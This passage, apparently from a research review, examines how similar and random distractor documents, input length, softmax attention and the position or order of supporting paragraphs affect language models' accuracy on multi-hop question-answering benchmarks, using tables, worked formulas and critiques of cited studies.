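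Their test of GPT-4o on RULER, a set of long-input tasks, is closer to multi-hop reading. On the task that uses HotpotQA questions, the model's score fell from 71.2 with 4,000 tokens of input to 63.2 with 128,000. When the model first copied out the relevant passages and then answered from the copy alone, it scored 73.2 and 65.4. The gap between short and long inputs stayed at about 8 points, but the short copy should have removed most of it if length mainly interfered with answering. Most of the loss probably occurs when the model looks for the passages among the distractors.

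### Similar and random documents in equal numbers

To test the effect of similarity, an experiment has to compare different kinds of distractors in equal numbers and of equal length. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Power of Noise* with Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that one passage can answer. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. The similar distractors were the passages ranked highest by a search for the question that didn't contain the answer, and the others were random passages. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 when the gold passage came last, just before the question.

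| Distractors added | Similar to the question | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

Similar passages lowered the model's score more than dissimilar ones did at every number of distractors, by about 6 points with one distractor and 17 to 19 with eight or more. Most of the drop came from the first similar passage, which lowered the score by 13.6 points, and the next 17 together lowered it by another 5. The other three models in the study lost only 2 to 7 points to the first similar passage.

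The first distractor also sharply lowered a small model's performance on MuSiQue. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) added one and then two distractors to the gold paragraphs, apparently using Google's Flan-T5-XL. One distractor lowered performance by 26% on two-hop questions, 13.5% on three-hop questions and 14.4% on four-hop questions, and a second lowered it further. The paper describes the longer questions as more resilient, but the difference may arise because one distractor makes up a third of a two-hop input and a fifth of a four-hop input. Gao and colleagues vary the share of hard distractors directly, in far longer inputs.

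Similar documents lower newer models' scores much less. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used 270 questions about long reports, papers and manuals. Each input contained the source document, either alone or with two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages. The similar documents shared the source's topic but did not contain the answer. The random documents were taken from the similar documents for other questions, so both kinds had the same origin and nearly the same length. A language model graded the answers.

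| Model | Source alone | 2 random | 2 similar | 4 random | 4 similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that similarity, not length, causes the losses. This fits the results for GPT-5 mini, which did significantly worse with similar documents than with random ones when the researchers combined the results for both numbers of documents (p = 0.016). It doesn't fit the average of the three models, which lost 2.5 points with four random documents and 4.2 with four similar ones. The extra 1.7 points are fewer than five questions out of 270, and the inputs with similar documents were also 6 to 11% longer.

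### Random documents that seemed to help

In a test by Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama 2 scored 2 points higher with 12 or 14 random passages added to the gold passage than with the gold passage alone. MPT, another model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 21.5 to 29.3, while Falcon only lost accuracy.

In a more realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues gave Llama 2 four search results, which did not always include the answer, and filled the remaining space with random passages. Accuracy rose from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped. The researchers suggest that a model sometimes concentrates its attention too narrowly and that random text prevents this, but they say a full theory remains an open problem.

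*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced these results and then varied the settings. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the answer was missing. The original setup also cut off every reply after 15 tokens and left out the chat format the models were trained on. The table shows accuracy with the gold passage alone and with 14 random passages before it, after each successive correction to these settings.

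| Settings | Llama 2, gold only | Llama 2, 14 random | Llama 3, gold only | Llama 3, 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat format added | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| "NO-RES" and five-token rule removed | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

For Llama 3, the effect of the same 14 passages ranged from a gain of 53 points to a loss of 32. With the original prompt and only the gold passage, 73.6% of its replies contained placeholder text such as a row of underscores. Adding random passages made such replies rarer, so the passages appeared to help. After the chat format was added, the 15-token limit cut off many replies, more often when random passages were present.

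With all the corrections, 14 random passages lowered the scores of the five models in the study by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a differently worded prompt, the one small exception was Qwen2.5, which gained 2 points.

Mazuryk and colleagues also report that the benefit didn't come from the original study's use of models compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Their figures support this for MPT but not for Llama 2, whose accuracy at 16 bits fell from 60.9 to 53.6 with 14 random passages.

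The test with similar passages was not repeated under the corrected settings, so refusals and cut-off replies may also explain part of Llama 2's 13.6-point drop when a single similar passage was added.

In the test by Levy and colleagues, the MuSiQue gains came from replacing other filler with random documents, so they don't show whether random documents are better than no filler. Lee and colleagues made that comparison on MuSiQue, and adding one random document lowered every model's score.

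### Which effects the evidence separates

Studies have isolated the effect of similarity better than the effects of number or length. Cuconasu and colleagues varied similarity while holding number and length fixed, and Luo and colleagues came close to doing so. Both found that similar documents do more harm than random ones, although the difference was small and inconsistent in the newer models. Neither study used multi-hop questions. The strongest evidence for those comes from Lee and colleagues, whose hard distractors may mislead models more than ordinary search results do.

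Du and colleagues separated length from distraction, and the effect was large only in small models. Their tasks didn't involve several documents, so the size of the effect on multi-hop questions is unknown.

No study isolates the effect of the number of documents. Trivedi and colleagues lengthened the input when they added paragraphs, and Levy and colleagues changed the kind of text when they removed paragraphs. A cleaner test would present the same text either as 20 short documents or merged into 10 titled documents, so that only the document boundaries differed.

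Even a complete set of such tests couldn't divide a distractor gap into fixed shares. In the MuSiQue experiment, changing the source of the distractors lowered performance more than twice as much with 20 paragraphs as with 10, so the share due to the source depends on the number of paragraphs.

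## A proposed explanation from the attention mechanism

In the test by Cuconasu and colleagues, the first similar passage caused most of the drop in Llama 2's score. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in much longer inputs, and they attribute it to how a language model divides its attention among the tokens it reads.

### Raising the share of hard distractors

Gao and colleagues built inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, each with one gold passage among distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each. At each length, they tested twelve proportions of hard distractors, from 0 to 100%. The other distractors were either the easy filler about green grass or random Wikipedia passages. The questions came from HotpotQA and three single-hop sets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA), with 200 questions per setting.

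If every hard distractor did the same harm, the first 10% of them would cause 10% of the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, with 128,000 tokens and easy filler, they caused 58% of it. Accuracy fell from 68.0 with no hard distractors to 45.5 at 10% and 29.5 at 90%. (It was 32.5 at 100%, and taking that as the end point makes the figure 63%.)

This table gives the accuracy on HotpotQA at 128,000 tokens for four shares of hard distractors.

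| Model | Other distractors | 0% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Easy filler | 51.0 | 32.0 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random passages | 26.0 | 23.0 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy filler | 70.0 | 60.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random passages | 49.0 | 51.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy filler | 68.5 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random passages | 24.5 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
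| Qwen3-Next-80B | Easy filler | 90.0 | 84.5 | 76.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Random passages | 69.0 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 69.5 |

With easy filler, the first 10% of hard distractors caused at least about two thirds of every model's loss. A 1% share, about ten passages, lowered scores by 5.5 to 19 points.

With random passages, the scores barely changed, and two of the models ended within a point of their starting scores. The random passages had already lowered the scores by 21 to 44 points compared with the filler. On HotpotQA, the steep early fall therefore appears only with the filler, a repeated sentence that no search engine would return. On Natural Questions, it also appears with random passages. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.5 to 66.0 at 10% and 62.5 at 100%.

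The effect is also weaker in short inputs. At 4,000 tokens, the length closest to the original HotpotQA inputs, Qwen3-Next-80B lost 7 points between 0 and 100%, including 2 in the first 10%. The original inputs would all be at 100%, because a search supplied every distractor.

### How attention divides among tokens

A language model contains many attention heads, which are components that pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model is about to write the next token, each head gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it seems. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

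weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The weights add up to 1, so any attention a distractor gains comes from other tokens. Because of the exponential, a token that scores one point higher gets 2.7 times the weight. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with scores of 9 for a gold passage, 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for an easy one. If the input had only one token of each kind, the gold token would get 73% of the attention, the hard distractor 27% and the easy one 0.02%.

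### The formula for attention on the gold passage

The margin of a distractor is the gold passage's score minus the distractor's score. Let the gold passage have a score of *z* and a length of *T*g tokens. The distractors have *T*d tokens in total, and a proportion *p* of them are hard. Hard distractors have a margin of Δh, and the weaker ones (easy or random) have a larger margin of Δe. The softmax sum then has four parts:

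gold passage: *T*g × e^*z*

weaker distractors: (1 − *p*) × *T*d × e^(*z* − Δe)

hard distractors: *p* × *T*d × e^(*z* − Δh)

other tokens, such as the question and instructions: a fixed amount

The share of attention on the gold passage is the first part divided by the sum of all four. Dividing the top and bottom by the first part gives:

attention on the gold passage = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb* + *c*)

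Here *a* is the total weight, relative to the gold passage, that the distractors would have if all were weak, *b* is the same quantity if all were hard, and *c* is the relative weight of the other tokens.

Gao and colleagues define *a* as *T*d × e^(−Δe) and *b* as *T*d × e^(−Δh), without dividing by *T*g. These definitions are exact only if the gold passage is a single token. With 128,000 distractor tokens and a margin of 8.3 for the filler, they would give the gold passage 3% of the attention even when every distractor is filler. Dividing by a gold length of 125 tokens gives about 80%. The ratio of *b* to *a* is the same in both versions.

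The hypothetical values *a* = 0.1, *b* = 34 and *c* = 0 would fit 100 distractors, each the same length as the gold passage, with margins of 1.1 for hard distractors and 6.9 for weak ones.

| Share of hard distractors | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 1.10 | 1.44 | 4.49 | 18.05 | 35.00 |
| Attention on the gold passage | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Every extra 10% of hard distractors adds 3.39 to the denominator. The first 10% raises it from 1.10 to 4.49, which cuts the gold passage's attention share by 76%. The last 10% raises it by only about 11%, so the share hardly changes. The slope of the curve is −(*b* − *a*) ÷ denominator², which is about a thousand times steeper at 0% hard distractors than at 100%.

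The curve is less steep if *c* is large. In the worked example, the first 10% of hard distractors causes 78% of the total fall in attention, but it would cause 66% with *c* = 1 and 42% with *c* = 5. In practice, *c* could be large because models often put much of their attention on the first few tokens of the input, called attention sinks, regardless of what they mean. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that after standard fine-tuning only 13.5% of a model's attention went to the content of its input.

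### Measuring the margins

Most attention heads don't retrieve relevant passages, so an average over all of them would be uninformative. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find those that do, called retrieval heads. The method adds up the attention each head sends from the question to the gold documents and keeps the top 1 to 2% of heads. When the researchers switched off 32 of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of all its heads, the model almost completely failed to find a sentence planted in a long text.

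Gao and colleagues adapted this method to use the scores before softmax, because in inputs of 128,000 tokens the weights became too small for the computer to represent. They picked the heads with 50 questions and measured the margins on another 150. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gold passage scored about 7 to 10 points above the easy filler but only 2 to 3 above the hard distractors. The average gap between the two margins was 5.83, so one hard distractor token had roughly 340 times (e^5.83) the weight of one filler token. At that ratio, if hard distractors made up 10% of the distractor tokens, they would receive about 97% of the attention on all distractors. The gap in Llama-3.2-1B was 6.52.

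The gap shrank from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were. Gao and colleagues argue that this strengthens their explanation, because the first hard distractors have the greatest advantage over the filler. Their argument holds if the hard distractors lost weight as they became more common, but the gap would also shrink if the filler gained weight.

The formula also gives every token in a group the same average score, although softmax depends heavily on the highest scores. Two distractor tokens with margins of 0 and 5 have an average margin of 2.5, which predicts a combined weight of 0.16 relative to a gold token. Their real combined weight is 1.01, nearly all of it from the first token. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) builds its theory on this point, attributing a head's failures mainly to its single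 strongest distractor and secondarily to the growing sum of weaker ones. A larger set of distractors does more harm partly because it is more likely to include a very strong one.

Gao and colleagues measured margins only in these two Llama models, and outsiders can't measure them in closed models. Whether the leading models of late 2026 have similar margins is unknown.

### Attention and accuracy

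Gao and colleagues measured both margins and accuracy, but did not relate the two question by question. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, did so for five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in each input, and the model had to complete the code. Liu measured the attention on that sentence and how much the surrounding text lowered the probability of the right code.

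Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the attention share explained 35 to 58% of the variation in this loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the input length explained 2 to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention share fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply. A model may therefore tolerate a moderate drop in attention but fail abruptly when the share falls further.

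The logarithm of the attention share predicted the loss better than the share itself, which weakens the predicted early fall in accuracy. In the worked example, the first 10% of hard distractors causes 41% of the total change on a logarithmic scale, compared with 78% on the ordinary scale. Both figures are well above the 10% expected if every distractor did equal harm.

Liu also found that, in inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 when no other sentence gave a different code for the same word, and 0.25 to 0.52 when at least one did. Sentences in the same format about other words had almost no effect. Most distractors in the three benchmarks are closer to these sentences about other words, since a paragraph on the Minsk Region doesn't contradict anything about Miller County. But Liu's question contains the exact word to look for, while a multi-hop question often omits the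 name that would distinguish a gold paragraph from the distractors.

### Changing the attention

If hard distractors receive too much attention, sharpening the softmax should help. This means dividing every attention score by a temperature below 1, which widens the margins between scores. Gao and colleagues tried a temperature of 0.9 with Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, and accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They suggest that a model trained at a temperature of 1 can't adapt to another value without further training. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* identifies another risk, that a sharper head may put all its attention on a distractor that resembles the evidence.

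*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from tuning the temperature to the input length. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 46 to 51 on HotpotQA questions with 128,000 tokens of input, but fell from 61 to 56 on a set of multiple-choice questions. The fix that failed for Gao and colleagues can therefore work on some tasks, but it isn't reliable.

Ye and colleagues' own method raises the weight of selected tokens only. As the model writes each token, the method uses the model's retrieval heads to identify which parts of the input matter, then raises the weight of those parts in all heads. This brought the same two scores to 52 and 62. The researchers changed the attention but not the text, so this result is better evidence that attention affects accuracy than a correlation would be.

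Other researchers change the model or its training. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also attributes failures on inputs of about a million tokens to the spreading of attention. One remedy it studies multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length, and another keeps only a shortlist of documents before the model answers. *Revisiting Long-Context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (Tang et al., 2026) reports that even simple suppression of irrelevant text raised attention on the important tokens and improved the model's predictions.

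### Removing distractors or shortening the text

Filtering search results both removes distractors and shortens the input. Gao and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They started one series of inputs with 80% hard and 20% random passages and removed only hard ones, shortening the input from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens. They started the other with 20% hard and 80% random passages and removed only random ones.

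Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series as the inputs were shortened to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors gave higher accuracy only at 27,000 tokens, where they made up 3% of the distractors in one series and 97% in the other. In another test, Gao and colleagues shortened the inputs while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose as the text got shorter, and the three curves largely overlapped. They conclude that most of the benefit of filtering comes from the shorter text, unless the filter removes almost every hard distractor.

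These results are hard to reconcile with the formula, in which the total amount of hard text matters and filler hardly does. The series that lost only random passages kept about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors. If a random token had 1/340 the weight of a hard one, deleting all the random text would change attention on the gold passage by about 1%. Either random passages compete for attention much more strongly than the filler whose margin Gao and colleagues measured, or length lowers accuracy in some other way.

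Their accuracy tables can be used to check the effect of easy filler. An input of 32,000 tokens with 80% hard distractors and one of 128,000 tokens with 20% both contain about 26,000 tokens of hard text, but the longer one has 96,000 more tokens of filler.

| Model | Natural Questions, 32,000 tokens | Natural Questions, 128,000 tokens | HotpotQA, 32,000 tokens | HotpotQA, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
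| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 70.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 34.0 | 44.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 83.0 | 81.5 | 73.5 | 68.5 |

The scores for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B on Natural Questions are almost equal, as the formula predicts. Qwen2.5-7B lost 23 points on Natural Questions and 17 on HotpotQA, so the extra length lowered its scores in a way the formula doesn't cover. All four models scored lower on HotpotQA with the longer input, but the differences for the smallest and largest models could be due to chance with 200 questions.

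Liu found that length did not hurt Qwen2.5-1.5B, which completed the codes almost perfectly with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Blocking the model from attending to the same text lowered its accuracy by 46 points. This supports the suspicion that the blocked filler itself lowered accuracy in the tests by Du and colleagues. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible filler and 53.9% when that filler was blocked.

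The formula uses the number of tokens but not the boundaries between documents, so it cannot explain an effect of the number of documents, which Levy and colleagues tried to isolate.

### One gold passage or several

Gao and colleagues define the gold passage only as the text that yields the answer, and they don't explain how they reduced HotpotQA's two gold paragraphs to one. If they kept just the paragraph containing the answer, the first hop was missing from the input. A model could still answer many questions, as the graduate students did in the study by Min and colleagues, but it could not link two paragraphs. The missing paragraph might also have been included as a hard distractor, because it resembles the question and usually doesn't contain the answer. That could be one reason hard distractors did no more harm than random ones on HotpotQA.

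If the two paragraphs were joined into one passage, the model could find both facts together, which is easier than finding them separately. Either way, the HotpotQA results don't measure how distractors affect linking facts from separate paragraphs.

When a question has several gold paragraphs, each has its own margin. In the MuSiQue question about Lloyd Dane's home county, the paragraph that places Eldon in Miller County is not about Dane. Until the model has linked Dane to Eldon, a paragraph about another county may score higher. In an invented example with 18 distractors of equal length, the Eldon paragraph gets about 14% of the attention they share if it leads them by 1.1 points, and 2% if it trails them by one point. Once the model has written "Eldon" in its reasoning, the paragraph should score higher. This may help explain why, in tests by Li and colleagues, written reasoning helped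 models more when distractors were present. The prompt can presumably shift the scores too, since Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy by naming the gold documents in it.

The total attention on all gold paragraphs can hide this problem, because one paragraph may get nearly all of it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues use this kind of total when they look for retrieval heads. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) also proves its result for a total: the combined attention on a set of useful tokens shrinks towards zero as the number of distractors with nearly equal scores grows.

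Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator*, looked for attention heads that focus on the bridge between two hops. They used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching, and told it to find the evidence that leads to the next document. On 400 examples from 2WikiMultiHopQA, the heads that focused most on the bridging phrase were in the middle and later layers, and the pattern was similar on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Because the model was told to look for the bridge, the result doesn't establish that a model does the same when it is only asked to answer a question.

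Ye and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on attention over several steps. In their artificial task, the model gets a long list of links between points and must follow them from a start to a target, so each step depends on the one before. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. Its retrieval heads still ranked the right link among the top 5% in most steps, but the share of attention on that link fell along with accuracy.

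With 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B found the full path 19% of the time. Raising the weight of the tokens that its retrieval heads picked at each step increased this to 33%, while using randomly chosen heads gave 20%. Fixing the set of tokens at the start gave only 23%, so most of the gain came from updating the set at each step.

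## Experiments that move or reorder the supporting paragraphs

Most distractor experiments left the gold paragraphs in arbitrary places in the input. Other experiments keep the question and paragraphs the same and change only where the gold paragraphs appear. Because the input always holds the same information, any change in score must come from how the model uses the positions.

### The middle of a long input

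The best-known result of this kind comes from *Lost in the Middle*, which tested models on 2,655 Google searches. For each search, the models received the one Wikipedia passage containing the answer, plus 9, 19 or 29 passages that a search engine ranked as most relevant but that lacked the answer. The paper then moved the answer passage through the input. Accuracy was high when that passage came first or last and lower when it was in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20% at worst. With 20 or 30 passages in total, its lowest score was below its score with no passages.

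Putting the question both before and after the documents hardly changed this pattern.

The effect is smaller in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* with 20 documents, 500 English questions and five positions for the gold document. The gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, 3.5 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 2.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Most models still scored higher when the gold document was near the start or end than when it was in the middle, and thinking mode made DeepSeek's scores more even across positions. But the distractors were random documents, which are easier to dismiss than search results. Chance alone also produces some gap between the best and worst of five scores, so a gap of 2 points on 500 questions is weak evidence of bias.

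Position affects accuracy differently in other tests. In *HELMET* (2024), which uses inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best when the answer was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with it in the middle than at the start. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) places a school mathematics problem within about 8,000 tokens of other text. One Qwen model solved 4% of the problems placed in the middle, and a second copy in the middle didn't help. With a copy at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their scores for problems placed only at the end. This test has only 50 problems per setting, and it places the task itself within the other text, whereas a benchmark question is at the start or end of the input.

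Reordering real search results seems to matter less. In *Attention Basin* (2025), HotpotQA accuracy was 42.6% with five retrieved documents in random order and 44.7% when they were ordered to suit the model's attention. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a finding that position bias becomes marginal in practical retrieval, where distractors are subject to the same bias as the gold text.

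### Two gold paragraphs

A multi-hop question has at least two gold paragraphs, so their order and the distance between them can vary as well as their positions. In a 20-paragraph input, one gold paragraph can occupy 20 positions, two can occupy 190 pairs of positions (380 if order counts), and four can occupy 4,845 sets of positions. Changing the distance between two paragraphs requires moving at least one of them, so an effect of distance is easy to confuse with an effect of position.

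Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, tested nine placements of two gold paragraphs among 20. The gold paragraphs were adjacent in five placements and separated by distractors in four. The questions came from the second half of each benchmark's validation set, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The table gives GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on two-hop questions.

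| Places of the gold paragraphs | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 76.7 | 65.8 | 56.2 |
| 5 and 6 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 43.5 |
| 10 and 11 | 71.4 | 58.0 | 41.2 |
| 15 and 16 | 72.8 | 60.2 | 43.9 |
| 19 and 20 | 73.9 | 63.1 | 52.7 |
| 1 and 5 | 73.8 | 63.6 | 53.8 |
| 5 and 10 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 40.9 |
| 10 and 15 | 70.2 | 56.4 | 38.2 |
| 15 and 20 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 45.2 |

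Baker and colleagues find that adjacent placements scored higher on average, and conclude that accuracy depends on the distance between the gold paragraphs as well as on their positions. But this average favours adjacent pairs, because two of the five adjacent placements put both paragraphs at an edge of the input, where models do best, and none of the separated placements do.

The individual scores allow a fairer comparison. If distance had no effect, the score with the supporting paragraphs at places 10 and 15 should be about halfway between the scores with them at 10 and 11 and at 15 and 16. On MuSiQue, that midpoint is 42.6 and the actual score was 38.2, so separating the paragraphs lowered the score by 4.4 points. The next table averages this drop over the four separated placements and compares it with the gap between the best and worst adjacent placements. MPT-7B is an open model from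 2023.

| Model | Benchmark | Best minus worst position | Average cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | HotpotQA | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | MuSiQue | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| MPT-7B | HotpotQA | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| MPT-7B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 6.7 | −0.1 |
| MPT-7B | MuSiQue | 17.6 | 1.0 |

The position of the supporting paragraphs affected scores several times as much as the distance between them, except for MPT-7B on HotpotQA, where separating the paragraphs lowered scores by 4 to 7 points in every placement. This comparison is rough because it assumes that the effects of two positions average out.

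The remedies Baker and colleagues tried didn't remove the effect of position. Asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to reason step by step left a 14-point gap between its best and worst adjacent placements on MuSiQue. Summarising each paragraph narrowed the gap to about 7 points but lowered the best score from 56 to 41, presumably because the summaries left out needed facts.

### Order and the causal mask

In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) changed the order of the gold paragraphs in MuSiQue. In "forward" order, the paragraphs follow the sequence of reasoning hops, and "backward" order reverses this.

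They expected a difference because most current language models use a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later tokens. In the question about Lloyd Dane's home county, suppose the paragraph on Eldon comes before the paragraph on Dane. The model then processes the Eldon paragraph without the information that Dane came from there. When it generates its answer, it can attend to both paragraphs, but it can't reprocess the first using the second. In forward order, the paragraph on Dane comes first, so the model can use it when processing the Eldon paragraph.

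The team tested eight Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, both as released and after further training on MuSiQue. They also trained a version with a modified attention mask, which lets all input tokens attend to each other and keeps the causal restriction only for answer tokens. The table gives accuracy in forward order minus accuracy in backward order.

| Model | As released, direct answer | Trained on MuSiQue | Trained with two-way attention |
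|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.8 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.4 | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Average of all eight | 0.3 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

All eight trained models did better in forward order. The training data doesn't explain this, since its gold paragraphs were in no particular order. Two-way attention cut the average difference between orders by more than half and also raised accuracy, for example from 58.1 to 63.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. This is good evidence that the causal mask contributes to the order effect in trained models.

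The mask is not the whole cause, though. The released models have the same mask, and order made no consistent difference to their scores. On a set of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, the released Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.6 points higher in backward order. Google's Flan-T5 models process the input in both directions before generating output, yet the 3-billion-parameter version scored 4.6 points higher in forward order. T0 and T0pp, which have the same kind of architecture but different training data, showed no such advantage, so Huang and colleagues attribute Flan-T5's advantage to its training data.

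They also tested the effect of distance between gold paragraphs by fixing the last one at the end of the input and placing zero to five distractors between each gold paragraph and the next. The released Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy as the distance grew, while the versions trained on MuSiQue were more stable. As described above, this design confuses distance with position. In a four-hop question with five distractors in each gap, the gold paragraphs are at places 2, 8, 14 and 20, so most of them are no longer near the favoured end of the input.

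One result suggests that the arrangement of all the paragraphs matters more than the order of the supporting paragraphs alone. Researchers shuffled each question's 20 paragraphs 20 times, ran Qwen2.5-7B on every version, and kept the answer from the version in which the model's attention to any single paragraph was highest. Accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. In most of the selected versions, the last supporting paragraph was near the end of the input.

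### Distractors between the hops in several languages

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, placed distractors between a question's two gold paragraphs, and the paragraphs were sometimes in different languages. They took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, removed any that their models could answer with a gold paragraph missing, and translated the rest into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

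The F1 of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters fell as more distractors were inserted. Distractors on the same topic as the first gold paragraph lowered scores more than random ones did. Scores were also lower when the second-hop paragraph came first.

Meng and colleagues ran this test only on questions that the model had answered correctly while failing the first-hop sub-question. Because all the original answers were correct, almost any change to the input could only lower the score. The same selection affects the reversed-order results if the model's original correct answers came from inputs in forward order, as seems likely. The difference between related and random distractors is more reliable because both conditions used the same questions.

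Across the models tested, changing the language of the second-hop paragraph, which contains the answer, lowered F1 by 8.5 points on average, compared with 0.8 points for the first-hop paragraph.

### Eighteen documents in three blocks

Zhang and colleagues divided their 18-document inputs into beginning, middle and end blocks to separate the effect of the gold paragraphs' position from the effect of the distance between them. In one test, both gold paragraphs were in the same block, with one in first place and the other between one and five places later. In the other test, they were in different blocks, in the same place within each.

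On MuSiQue, moving the second paragraph within a block typically changed exact match by at most 3 points, while moving both paragraphs to another block changed it by 8.3 points on average. The table gives exact match for three models, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was tested on only 600 questions.

| Gold paragraphs | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the beginning | 29.7 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
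| Both in the middle | 18.7 | 28.2 | 32.0 |
| Both at the end | 15.0 | 27.6 | 32.8 |
| Beginning and middle | 21.5 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| Beginning and end | – | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| Middle and end | – | 27.7 | 31.8 |

These models perform best when the gold paragraphs are at the beginning. When the paragraphs are at the end, performance is about as bad as when they are in the middle, or worse, so it does not follow a U-shaped curve.

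When one gold paragraph was at the beginning and the other in the middle, Ministral scored 21.5, below 24.2, the average of its scores for the two blocks. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect. In their account, multi-hop reasoning succeeds only as often as the model finds the least visible of the paragraphs it needs.

A simpler rule predicts part of the same result. Suppose a model notices each paragraph independently, with a probability that depends on the block, and needs both. If *b* and *m* are these probabilities for the beginning and the middle, and *s* is the chance of answering once it has noticed both, then:

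both at the beginning = *s* × *b*²

both in the middle = *s* × *m*²

one in each = *s* × *b* × *m* = √(both at the beginning × both in the middle)

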